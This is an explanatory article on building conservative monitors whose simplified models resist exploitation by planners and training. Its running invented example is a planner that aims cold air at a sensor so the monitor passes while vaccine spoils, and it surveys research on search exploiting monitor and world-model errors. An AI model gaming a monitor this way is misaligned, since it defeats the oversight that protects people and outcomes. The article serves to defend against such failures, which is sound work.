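# Conservative Abstraction Under Adversarial Optimisation

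## How a simplified model can pass a harmful change

A monitor is a procedure that checks whether a system is in an acceptable state. Examples include smoke detectors, fraud filters and programs that check a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. Almost all monitors use a simplified model of the world that treats many different situations as the same, so they can approve a bad situation that matches a good one in the few respects the model records. Conservative abstraction is a way of building such models to limit this risk. A conservative monitor returns "unknown" wherever it lacks grounds for "pass".

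The risk is greatest when a program searches for actions that the monitor will approve. A planner compares many courses of action and keeps the one with the best score. Training similarly adjusts a machine-learning system towards whatever scores well. Either process can arrive at exactly the cases where the simplified model is wrong. Work on the problem draws on formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification), statistics, machine learning, and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

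### Cells and verdicts

A *concrete state* is a detailed state of the world. An *abstraction* maps concrete states to fewer, simpler states. A *cell* is the set of all concrete states that map to the same simpler state. For example, a thermometer that shows whole degrees puts air at 4.8 °C and air at 5.2 °C in the same cell, whatever the humidity.

Most differences that an abstraction drops are harmless. A *value-relevant difference* makes one concrete state acceptable and another unacceptable. When an abstraction drops such a difference, it creates a *mixed cell*, which contains both acceptable and unacceptable concrete states.

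The basic rule for a monitor has three verdicts. It answers "pass" if every concrete state in the cell is acceptable, "fail" if every one is unacceptable, and "unknown" if the cell is mixed. In symbols, let G be the set of acceptable concrete states and C the cell that the monitor sees. "Pass" requires C ⊆ G, "fail" requires that C and G have no member in common, and "unknown" covers the rest. A monitor can go wrong in two ways, which have very different costs:

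| Verdict | The state is acceptable | The state is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | correct | silent pass |
| Fail | false alarm | correct |
| Unknown | false alarm | harm not approved |

The basic rule prevents silent passes because the monitor returns "pass" only when every state in the true state's cell is acceptable. False alarms can still occur, but only in mixed cells. No other monitor that uses the same abstraction can avoid both errors there, because it must give every state in a cell the same verdict. A "pass" would be a silent pass for the unacceptable states, and any other verdict would be a false alarm for the acceptable ones.

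All of this assumes that the builders know what each cell contains.

### The cold store

In an invented example, a planner runs the refrigeration of a vaccine store by controlling the compressor, fans and vents. The vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The monitor reads a single temperature sensor, so the abstraction is the sensor reading. The concrete state includes everything the reading leaves out, such as the vaccine's own temperature, the position of the vents and whether the door is shut.

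In the logs, the sensor reads between 3 and 7 °C, and the vaccine's temperature is always within 0.5 °C of the reading. The vaccine is therefore between 2.5 and 7.5 °C, which is inside the limits, so the builders set the monitor to return "pass" for every reading from 3 to 7 °C.

Then the operators instruct the planner to save energy, as long as the monitor still returns "pass". Cooling a few litres of air takes less energy than cooling a room, so the planner turns the vents to send cold air only to the sensor. The sensor reads 5 °C while the vaccine is at 14 °C, and the monitor returns "pass".

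The sensor correctly measured the air around it, and the monitor worked as specified. The builders were wrong about what the cell "5 °C" contained. Every logged state in that cell had the vaccine between 4.5 and 5.5 °C, so the cell seemed to contain only acceptable states. But the real cell contains every state in which the sensor reads 5 °C, including some where the vaccine is warm, so it was mixed from the start.

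If the builders apply the basic rule to the real cells, the monitor returns "unknown" at 5 °C. It also returns "unknown" at every other reading, because almost any reading can occur with either good or spoiled vaccine if the vents are in the right position. The monitor therefore never passes anything, which makes it useless to the store. One option is *refinement*, which means splitting a cell so that the monitor can distinguish states it had merged. If the monitor also reads the vent position, "5 °C with the vents in their normal position" becomes a separate cell, which may justify a "pass" if nothing else can make the sensor reading differ from the vaccine's temperature. Another option is to show that the bad states cannot occur, perhaps because a bolt holds the vents in place. Both options need grounds beyond a long run of good log entries, and flagging too many mixed cells causes false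 alarms.

### Distribution shift and optimisation pressure

The cold store could have failed without any planner. Suppose the door seal wears out during a hot summer, and warm air collects around the top shelf while the sensor, near the floor, still reads 5 °C. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a monitor was built for and those in which it is used. Nothing selected the worn seal for its effect on the monitor, so if seals wear out in one store out of a thousand, roughly one store in a thousand has the problem, and a survey of old stores would give a fair idea of the risk.

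*Optimisation pressure* is search or training that selects actions for a high score, and so also selects for errors that raise the score. Under this pressure, how often an error occurred in the past doesn't reliably predict how often it will occur. In years of ordinary operation, nobody may ever have pointed the vents at the sensor, but a planner that finds this saves energy will do it every day.

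The two often come together, because a planner's search can itself move a system into unfamiliar conditions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how this happens in world models, which are learned models that predict the results of a sequence of actions. Developers usually train them on recordings of expert behaviour. The planner then adjusts its actions solely to improve the predicted result, whether or not an expert would act that way. This takes the model into situations that its training rarely or never covered, where its predictions are badly wrong, and small errors add up as it predicts further ahead. Search can also do damage in familiar conditions, and a short calculation shows why.

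### Why search finds errors

Suppose a planner compares n plans, and each plan's score equals its true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan picked without looking at the scores has an expected error of zero, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score.

If all the true values are equal, the highest score belongs to the plan with the largest error. All n errors lie below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating gives the probability density of the largest error, and its mean is

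E = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all real numbers. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the same integral as a special case of a formula for the r-th value in a sorted sample, along with code to evaluate it numerically.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect for decision-makers who rank alternatives by estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reports their result as 0.85 standard deviations for three alternatives and 1.54 for ten. A formula fitted to exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 2.5 for 100 alternatives and 3.2 for 1,000.

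The consequence for a monitor is worse than these figures suggest. Suppose that every plan is bad, with a true value of 0, and that the monitor passes any plan with a score above 2. A single plan gets through with a probability of 2.3%. The best of n plans gets through with probability 1 − Φ(2)ⁿ:

| Plans compared | Expected error of the winner | Chance that the winner is a silent pass |
|---|---|---|
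| 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost 100% |

As the number of plans rises from 10 to 1,000, the expected error only doubles, but the chance of a silent pass rises from 20% to nearly 100%. The monitor is equally accurate on a randomly chosen plan in every row.

Ben-Haim's proof that the winner's expected error is never negative does not assume a normal distribution, only that scores are right on average. Let w be the winner, b the truly best plan, s a plan's score and v its true value. Then s(w) − v(w) ≥ s(w) − v(b), because no plan has a higher true value than b, and s(w) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b), because no plan has a higher score than w. The expected value of s(b) − v(b) is zero, because which plan is truly best does not depend on the scores.

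The size of the error depends on the plans. The expected error is largest when all the plans have the same true value. When some plans are clearly better than others, the winner is more often a plan that is truly better, and the expected error shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected numbers for this finding after discovering a mistake in their simulation, but the direction of the effect stayed the same. Errors shared by all the plans also matter less. A sensor that reads half a degree low whichever plan the planner chooses does not help one plan beat another. Search exploits errors that differ from plan to plan, such as those that depend on where the vents point.

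Smith and Winkler recommend treating each score sceptically and combining it with a prior estimate of the plan's value. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions for this. They would be hard to obtain in the cold store, where the error is 9 °C, eighteen times the largest error in the logs. A prior fitted to those logs would give such an error almost no probability.

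### Whether a monitor needs an adversary

Researchers often describe this kind of failure in the language of computer security, as an attack on the monitor. One objection is that nobody is attacking, since the operators of the cold store want good vaccine and the planner is not hostile to them. *AI safety mindset*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, partly accepts this objection. It says that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls that "a large 'if'". A sceptic in the essay *Where does adversarial pressure come from* goes further. He agrees that a misaligned superintelligence would game any specification, but asks why anyone would have one.

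The usual reply is that the planner's own search has the same effect as an adversary. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about secure software, gives an example. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may still find one. The security expert in the dialogue explains that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, because the program breaks when a process selects for rare states, whether or not anyone intends harm.

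In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) call planning "effectively an adversarial attack" on the planner's own model. They trained a neural network on data from conventional controllers to predict the behaviour of a simulated chemical reactor, then used an optimiser to search for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly. When the researchers applied it in the simulator, the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit of 300 kPa.

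In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how the damage grows with the amount of search. They used published world models and a common planner, the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round they ran the current plan in a simulator. In a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost kept falling even after the plans started getting worse. Researchers have found a similar decline when training optimises a *proxy*, a measured score that stands in for what people value.

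These failures can occur even when every action is ordinary. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, only 3% of the planned actions lay outside the range of the training data. When Tian and colleagues forced every action back into that range, the final plan still failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, because the model mispredicted the combination of actions.

However, planners do not always exploit their models' errors. How much they do depends on the strength of the search and the errors it can reach. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. In the room task, the search exploited a defect in the training data, where position labels disagreed with the images. Boney and colleagues saw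 no exploitation in balancing a pole on a cart, where the planner has few choices to make and the model was soon accurate. With a simulated running robot, which has more joints to control, a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model easily, and a sampling-based one did so less.

A better objection is that a planner need not search every possible plan. *Where does adversarial pressure come from* also raises it, asking why anyone would build a generator of all possible plans when they could build a generator of plans similar to past ones. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* concedes that modern deep learning does not work like a planner facing a grader. The first essay offers a reply that does not depend on that picture. Safety rests on assumptions, and a more capable system is better at finding out what is true, so it is more likely to run into any assumption that is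 false. This is less convincing than the reply based on search, because a system may discover that the monitor has a blind spot and have no use for it.

Whether the search benefits from exploiting the monitor depends largely on how the two are connected. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a system is more likely to exploit another system that checks it if it is trained to optimise the checker's output. The danger is smaller if the goal of the optimisation is largely independent of that output. In the cold store example, if the operators had told the planner only to save energy and had never mentioned the monitor, the plan that used the least energy would have been to switch the cooling off. The sensor would have warmed up along with the vaccine, and its reading would soon have left the range that the monitor passes. Cooling the sensor alone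 uses energy, so it became useful only when the operators made "pass" a condition.

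## Choosing which differences the abstraction must keep

Builders must decide what a monitor will record before deciding how it will reach a verdict. Once the abstraction drops a difference, no later step can recover it, because the monitor treats every state in a cell alike. Suppose a cell holds 100 equally likely states, of which 99 are acceptable. In 100 typical cases, always returning "pass" gives one silent pass, and always returning "unknown" gives 99 false alarms. Choosing at random only mixes these errors. Returning "pass" 90% of the time gives an average of 0.9 silent passes and 9.9 false alarms.

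Suppose the bad state occurs once in a hundred cases, a silent pass costs L, and a false alarm costs c. Always answering "pass" is then cheaper than always raising an alarm if L is less than 99c. A store might accept that trade if a spoiled batch is cheap and a technician's visit is expensive. But a planner that gains from the bad state may produce it every time, and then a hundred passes cost 100L instead of L.

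As long as the bad state remains possible, only refinement can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a second reading splits the cell in two, with 90 acceptable states in one part and the other nine in the same part as the bad state. The monitor can now pass the 90, so the false alarms fall from 99 to 9, even though the new reading does not isolate the bad state.

Builders cannot refine the abstraction indefinitely, though, because each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible cells. Twenty features give about a million cells, most of which will never appear in any log. Builders therefore need a way to tell which states can safely share a cell.

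### When two states can share a cell

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward, have a similar problem, because planning is faster with fewer states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared several criteria for merging states. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action earns a reward and moves the system to a new state with a known probability.) Three of the criteria matter here, from the strictest to the loosest:

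- *Bisimulation* merges two states if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each cell.
- *Same optimal action values* merges two states if every action is worth the same in both, counting all later rewards and assuming the best choices from then on.
- *Same optimal action* merges two states if the same action is best in both.

Four invented states of the cold store show the difference. The planner gains 20 points for saving the main batch of vaccine, and loses 1 point for each unit of energy used and 5 for calling out a worker. It can cool the store or wait, and waiting spoils any vaccine that is still good.

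| State | What "cool" does | Value of "cool" | Value of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dry air | The compressor uses 5 units of energy and saves the batch | 15 | 0 |
| B: damp air | The same as in A | 15 | 0 |
| C: broken compressor | Outside air saves the batch, if a worker closes the vent an hour later | 15 | 0 |
| D: main batch already spoiled | The compressor uses 5 units of energy and saves a small batch worth 6 points | 1 | 0 |

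Bisimulation merges only A and B. Requiring equal action values merges C with them, and requiring only the same best action merges all four, because cooling is the best action in each. This last abstraction is enough for a planner that only has to choose the next action, but it is no use to a monitor, which could not distinguish A, where the vaccine is good, from D, where most of it has spoiled.

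Now suppose the price of energy doubles, which changes the goal. Cooling is then worth 10 points in A and B, 15 in C and −4 in D, where waiting is now better. Both looser criteria merged states that must now be kept separate, while A and B still match.

A change of policy can also change what an action is worth. If nobody calls out the worker at weekends, the outside air freezes the batch in C, and cooling there is worth nothing. The original value of 15 points depended on somebody closing the vent. Bisimulation does not depend on good choices later, so any policy that ignores humidity, even a bad one, has the same results in A as in B.

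Even bisimulation depends on the goal. If the owners decide that the box labels must stay legible, and damp air ruins labels, then A and B differ in a way that matters. States merged by bisimulation can stay merged under a new goal only if the new rewards are also equal throughout each cell.

For a monitor, the natural choice is bisimulation with acceptability as the reward. Two states then share a cell only if they are equally acceptable now and every action leads to the same cells with the same probabilities. This keeps differences that affect acceptability later as well as now. However, the builders must know everything that makes a state acceptable and how every action changes every state.

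### Actions that nobody has logged

Logs record only what past actions did, so a model that predicts them well may still be wrong about a new action. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives an example from driving. A model can learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse or the sensors degrade. Zou argues, without presenting measurements, that current world models often leave out the causal relationships and safety constraints needed to answer this. The cold store has the same problem. In its logs, the sensor reading and the vaccine's temperature move together, but bringing the reading to 5 °C may not bring the vaccine to 5 °C.

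*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple model gives correct answers to such questions. It compares a detailed causal model with a simple one. In both, each variable depends on its direct causes and on random outside influences. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the rest of the system to run as normal.

Two maps connect the models. One, τ, turns detailed states into simple states, and the other, ω, turns detailed interventions into simple ones. The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention i in a stated set,

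τ(Pᵢ) = Q_ω(i),

where Pᵢ is the probability distribution of detailed outcomes after i, and Q_ω(i) is the distribution of simple outcomes after the matching simple intervention. In other words, intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

The result depends on which interventions are in the set. Suppose the cold store would be at 20 °C without cooling. Each step on the compressor's dial cools the vaccine by 3 °C, wherever the vents point. It cools the sensor by 3 °C when the vents are in their normal position and by 7.5 °C when they are aimed at the sensor. The builders' simple model has no vents and predicts that at setting k the sensor and the vaccine will both be at 20 − 3k °C.

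In the logs, the vents are always in their normal position. With the vents there, both models give the same temperatures at every setting, such as 5 °C at setting 5, so the abstraction is exact for every logged action. The planner then aims the vents at the sensor and turns the dial to 2. In the detailed model, the sensor falls to 5 °C, but the vaccine falls only to 14 °C.

The builders now have to match this action to a simple intervention, and neither candidate works. "Set the dial to 2" predicts 14 °C for both the sensor and the vaccine, which is 9 °C too high for the sensor. "Bring the store to 5 °C" predicts 5 °C for both, which is 9 °C too low for the vaccine. More logs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the two models make the same predictions whenever the vents are in their normal position.

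The comparison covers only the variables in the simple model, so a low error is informative only if the builders have included the outcomes they value. If the simple model had contained only the sensor reading, "bring the store to 5 °C" would have had an error of zero while the vaccine spoiled.

### Measuring the error of an abstraction

Simple models rarely match detailed ones exactly, so *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) defines an abstraction error over stated sets of interventions and environments. An environment is a probability distribution over outside influences, such as the weather or the wear on a door seal. The error is the average or maximum distance between the two sides of the equation above, taken over every pair of intervention and environment.

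The choice between average and maximum error matters a great deal under optimisation pressure. If one logged action in a thousand aims the vents at the sensor and causes a 9 °C error, and the rest cause none, the average error is 0.009 °C, and only the maximum shows how much damage a planner could do.

Earlier methods for learning causal abstractions from data assumed a single fixed environment. Learning an abstraction that holds in every possible environment would need unlimited data. Felekis and colleagues instead considered all environments within a certain distance, or radius, of the one they had observed. Their training procedure repeatedly shifts the outside influences within that radius to make the error as large as possible, then adjusts the abstraction to reduce it. A larger radius protects against larger shifts but can make the abstraction less precise in normal conditions.

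They tested the method on simulations, battery manufacturing data and images of coloured digits, after adding noise or breaking an assumption of the model. They set the radius in two ways, by using a theorem based on the number of samples and by picking the radius that did best in each test. The table compares the errors with those from the same method at radius zero, which ignores shifts. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

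| Test | Radius zero | Radius from the theorem | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery data, full noise | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Digit images, full noise | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |
| Digit images, rotated by 30° | 1,781% | 102% | 28% |
| Linear simulation of lung cancer, some interventions wrongly matched | 306 | 459 | 304 |

The improvement on the images is very large, although radius zero did unusually badly there. A simpler method based on least squares had errors of 471 with noise and 277% with rotation. On the battery data, the improvement is much smaller than the standard deviations, which are around 150. In the lung cancer simulation, the radius from the theorem gave a worse result than no protection at all. Radius zero was also slightly better in the linear simulations when there was little or no noise. The best radius did well throughout, but a builder could not have chosen it without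 knowing which shift was coming.

The method has a more basic limitation when used to monitor a planner. It trains against the worst environment but averages over interventions, so it protects better against a hot summer than against a planner that looks for the worst action. It also handles only linear abstractions and assumes that the builders already know which variables affect which and how the interventions match up. The cold store's builders had left the vents out of their model, so they knew neither.

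### When the features behind a goal come apart

So far, the builders have known exactly what they value. Many goals are less definite, because people describe them using features that usually occur together. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where such features or concepts break down (AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*). *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, describes model splintering as ubiquitous, since concepts shift as the world changes.

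Armstrong's main example is happiness. Happy people tend to smile, to say that they are happy, and to have certain chemicals in their brains. But someone with paralysed facial muscles may be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. People rarely have to decide which feature counts as happiness, because in ordinary life the features occur together. An AI that is told to increase happiness could create situations in which they don't.

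*Reward splintering* occurs when an AI's goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new cases it meets. Suppose an AI earns a reward whenever someone clicks "I'm happy with that interaction", and it notices that the people who click also smile. The reward could stand for clicks or for smiles, but the choice hardly matters while the two go together. The reward splinters when the AI meets cases where they differ, such as a smiling person who leaves without clicking or a bored person who clicks at random.

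The AI's own actions can also separate the features. In the interview, Armstrong describes an AI that learned from pictures of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". Once it could change the captions, it could put "happy" under an unsmiling face. The planner in the cold store likewise separated two temperatures that had always matched.

To detect reward splintering, Armstrong proposes considering many candidate reward functions that fit the labelled examples. Each candidate r gets a weight f(r), which is higher if r fits the examples closely and is simple. Let m(r) be the highest expected score that any policy could achieve under r. The measure of splintering is

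Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The first term adds up the scores achievable with a separate policy designed for each candidate. The second is the best score one policy could achieve on the weighted mixture of all the candidates. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if a single policy is best for every candidate. A large difference means the candidates require different behaviour, which is a reason for the AI to become cautious or ask for advice.

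In the cold store example, one candidate awards 20 points if the sensor reads between 3 and 7 °C, and the other awards 20 points if the vaccine is between 2 and 8 °C. Both subtract a point per unit of energy, and each has a weight of one half. The planner can cool the whole room for 5 units or only the sensor for 2. Cooling the room scores 15 under both candidates. Cooling the sensor scores 18 under the sensor candidate and −2 under the vaccine candidate. The separate maxima, 18 and 15, average 16.5. The best score on the mixture is 15, from cooling the room, and the difference of 1.5 shows the splintering.

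But if the AI's model has no vents, it doesn't consider plans that cool only the sensor. Both maxima are then 15, so the difference is zero. The test can only find conflicts between features already in the model. Armstrong similarly says in the interview that one of the bigger challenges is getting the right candidate onto the list at all, and that asking people to choose between candidates is only a stopgap for current systems.

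He suggests that unlabelled data can help show which features are worth separating. In his example, each picture contains two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would be enough to classify the picture. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. In the cold store, the builders could put a thermometer in the vaccine and run the vents in odd positions for a day. They could then see that the two temperatures can differ without labelling the results as good or bad.

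Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a difficulty with this approach. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, grows longer almost every day, so any goal could in principle mean one thing up to a certain length and the opposite afterwards. Armstrong agreed that splintering in this sense happens constantly. He said that people easily recognise such features as irrelevant, and that the AI would have to get this information from human preferences or from its programmers. A monitor that treated every new feature as a possible split would never pass anything, so somebody still has to specify which features matter.

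Other critics have argued that much of this is ordinary distribution shift. If a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour, a white cat will fool it, even though the classifier's features have not changed. On this view, distribution shift happens to a system from outside, whereas splintering occurs when a system revises its own model. The two call for different precautions, such as watching the inputs to catch distribution shift and controlling the model's revisions to limit splintering. Armstrong replies that they lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a new theory of physics, and that methods for one may work for the other.

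The reply does not settle what the new term adds, but the examples point to a problem that a simple check for distribution shift would miss. When the planner turns the vents, the sensor still reads 5 °C, which is among the most common readings in the logs, so a program that looks for unusual readings will find nothing wrong. The monitor can detect the change only if it has a second feature that used to agree with the reading and no longer does.

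### A procedure, applied to the cold store

Builders can choose the features of an abstraction in four steps:

1. List the outcomes that people value, including any that have never been in danger.
2. List every action open to the planner, whether or not it appears in the logs.
3. For each action, ask whether it could ruin a valued outcome while the monitor's readings stay in the range that earns a "pass". If so, the action makes that cell mixed.
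4. For each mixed cell, add a feature that splits it, prevent the action, or let the monitor answer "unknown".

In the cold store, the valued outcome is that all the vaccine stays between 2 and 8 °C, so freezing matters as well as warming. The planner controls the compressor, the fans and the vents. Each of them can make the cell "5 °C" mixed:

| Action | What can happen while the sensor reads 5 °C | Feature that splits the cell |
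|---|---|---|
| Turn the vents | The vaccine warms if the cold air goes to the sensor, or freezes if it goes to one shelf | Vent position |
| Stop the fans | Cold air settles near the floor, where the sensor is, and the top shelf warms | Fan speed |
| Switch the compressor off for hours, then run it hard | The air cools within minutes, but the vaccine is still warm | How long the reading has been in range |

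The monitor can track all these features without a new sensor. It can read the vent position and fan speed from the planner's commands, if the equipment reliably carries them out, and it can store its own past readings. It then returns "pass" only if the vents are in their normal position, the fans are running, and the reading has stayed between 3 and 7 °C long enough for the vaccine to reach the temperature of the air. If these conditions hold in 970 of every 1,000 hours of good operation, the monitor gives 30 false alarms in that time, compared with 1,000 for the basic rule applied to the sensor reading alone.

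The builders should go through changes that nobody chooses, such as the worn door seal, in the same way. A record of the planner's commands won't reveal a worn seal, but a second sensor on the top shelf would. That sensor would also give the planner another small volume of air to cool, so the builders have to repeat the third step after every refinement. If they have a detailed model of the store, a program can do part of this work by finding the mixed cells.

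The second step is the weakest, because people forget actions or fail to imagine them. The builders can reduce the damage by letting the monitor return "pass" only for combinations of actions they have examined. If the operators later give the planner control of a dehumidifier, the monitor should return "unknown" whenever the dehumidifier is running, until someone has worked out how it affects the air around the sensor.

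## Proving a pass by over-approximating a model

A program can find mixed cells if the builders give it a detailed model of the store, such as a formula for how each state changes from one hour to the next. It calculates with whole cells because temperatures vary continuously, and it can't try infinitely many states one by one. For each cell, it works out an *over-approximation*, which is a set that contains every outcome the model allows and possibly some others. If every outcome in the set is acceptable, the monitor can return "pass" based on a proof rather than a run of good log entries.

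A monitor of this kind is *sound* relative to the detailed model, meaning it never gives a silent pass if the model is right. Outcomes in the set that the model rules out don't affect soundness, and can only cause false alarms when one of them is bad.

### Calculating with ranges

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of such calculations, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. Its abstraction map, α, turns a set of concrete states into the smallest abstract description that covers it. Its concretisation map, γ, turns a description into the set of all concrete states that fit it. If the descriptions are temperature ranges, α turns the readings 4.6, 5 and 5.3 °C into the range [4.6, 5.3], and γ turns that range into every temperature from 4.6 to 5.3 °C. Applying α and then γ can add states but never loses any. Unlike the cells described so far, these ranges may overlap.

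Let F be one step of the detailed model, applied to every state in a set, and let F♯ be the program's step, which works on descriptions. F♯ is sound if, for every description d,

F(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(F♯(d)).

Every state the detailed model can reach from d must fit the description the program calculates. If one step is sound, so is any number of steps in a row.

The program needs only a few rules for ranges. The sum of [p, q] and [r, s] is [p + r, q + s], and their difference is [p − s, q − r]. Multiplying [p, q] by a positive number k gives [kp, kq].

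In the cold store, suppose the vaccine closes a fifth of the gap between its own temperature, v, and the temperature of the air around it, a, every hour. The vaccine's temperature after an hour is then

v + 0.2(a − v).

The vaccine starts at 5 °C. While the fan runs, the air around it is between 4.5 and 5.5 °C. The gap a − v is therefore between −0.5 and 0.5, a fifth of it is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the vaccine will be between 4.9 and 5.1 °C. This range is within the limits of 2 and 8 °C, so the verdict is "pass". With the fan off, warm air may collect around the shelves, and a could be anywhere between 5 and 25 °C. The same calculation then puts the vaccine between 5 and 9 °C. Only part of this range is within the limits, so the verdict is "unknown".

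How the builders write a formula can affect the verdict. Suppose the fan is on, but the monitor measures the vaccine's temperature only to within half a degree, so v and a are both between 4.5 and 5.5 °C. The rules then give [−1, 1] for a − v and [4.3, 5.7] for the final result. The final range is wider than necessary because the program treats the two appearances of v in the formula as if they could have different values. If the builders write the same formula as 0.8v + 0.2a, where v appears once, the result is [4.5, 5.5].

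The difference grows when the program looks further ahead. With the first version, the range widens every hour and reaches 1.9 to 8.1 °C after seven hours, so the monitor returns "unknown". With the second version, the range after an hour is the same as at the start, so one calculation proves that the vaccine will stay between 4.5 and 5.5 °C for as long as the fan keeps running. Both versions are sound, but the first causes false alarms.

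According to the web page *Abstract Interpretation*, unsound tools are easy to design, and tools that are sound and always finish are much harder. No such tool can avoid false alarms for every program, because the problem is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case). But engineers have designed tools with very few false alarms for particular kinds of program, and companies use them.

### Unexplored states

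*Model checking* is a related method for models with a finite number of states. The model is a graph in which each state lists which facts are true there, and arrows lead to the states that can come next. A program searches the graph to check whether a property holds, such as "the vaccine is always in range". Large systems have more states than a program can search, so engineers often explore only part of the graph.

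Bruns and Godefroid (1999), in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, showed how to draw safe conclusions from a partial search. They allow any fact to be true, false or "unknown", and they represent everything unexplored by a single extra state in which every fact is unknown. The program then checks the property twice, once pessimistically, counting unknown facts against the property, and once optimistically, counting them in its favour. The property is true of the full system if the pessimistic check succeeds, and false if the optimistic check fails. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

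Suppose a program has explored some of the ways that tonight's plan for the cold store could unfold:

- If no explored path leads to an unexplored state, and the vaccine is in range throughout, both checks succeed and the plan passes.
- If the vaccine gets too warm on an explored path, both checks fail, whatever the unexplored states contain.
- If the vaccine is in range in every explored state, but one path leads to an unexplored state, only the optimistic check succeeds, and the answer is "unknown".

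The extra caution adds little running time. Bruns and Godefroid run both checks in one search, and its running time still grows in proportion to the length of the property and the size of the graph, as in ordinary model checking.

Their method can return "unknown" even when the answer is settled. It ranks the values in the order false, unknown, true, and gives "A and B" the lower of the two values and "A or B" the higher. Suppose the vaccine is in range, but nobody knows whether the fan is on. The property "the fan is on and the vaccine is in range, or the fan is off and the vaccine is in range" comes out as unknown, although it is true either way. As with the two appearances of v, the method doesn't take into account that both halves of the property are about the same fan. *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) introduced a stricter rule that avoids this problem by returning "unknown" only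 if one way of filling in the missing facts makes the property true and another makes it false.

### What may happen and what must happen

Merging states creates a different kind of uncertainty, about which cell comes next. One cell has a *may* transition to another if at least one concrete state in the first can move to the second, and a *must* transition if every concrete state in the first can.

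The may transitions include every move that the detailed model allows, so if no chain of them leads to a bad cell, the system can't reach that cell. A chain of must transitions to a bad cell shows that the system can reach it. Ordinary over-approximation uses only the may transitions, so it can prove that every behaviour has some property, but it can't prove that a bad behaviour exists. According to Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, models with both kinds of transition can be used to prove or disprove any property that the usual temporal logics can express, and checking them takes no more computation.

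The vaccine starts at 5 °C in every row of this table:

| What else the monitor records | Air around the vaccine | Vaccine after an hour | Transition to "too warm" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 to 25 °C | 4.9 to 9 °C | May | Unknown |
| Fan on | 4.5 to 5.5 °C | 4.9 to 5.1 °C | None | Pass |
| Fan off | 5 to 25 °C | 5 to 9 °C | May | Unknown |
| Fan off, air at most 20 °C | 5 to 20 °C | 5 to 8 °C | None | Pass |
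| Fan off, air above 20 °C | Above 20, up to 25 °C | Above 8, up to 9 °C | Must | Fail |

Recording whether the fan is on refines the model and lets the monitor pass every hour in which the fan runs. This doesn't help when the fan is off, so the monitor also needs a thermometer near the vaccine, which splits the remaining mixed cell at 20 °C.

### Letting failed proofs choose the refinement

The table is small enough for the builders to see which feature to add. In a large system, that is hard. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, describe the design of abstractions for industrial hardware as typically manual work that takes considerable creativity. Their method automates it by learning from proofs that fail:

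1. Build a coarse abstraction. The program derives the first one from the structure of the design it is checking.
2. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it also holds in the detailed model, and the work is done.
3. If the property fails, take the counterexample, which is a path through the abstraction that ends in a bad cell.
4. Try to follow the same path in the detailed model. If this succeeds, the fault is real.
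5. If it doesn't succeed, the counterexample is *spurious*, which means that it exists only because the abstraction merged too much. Split the cell where the path breaks down, and return to step 2.

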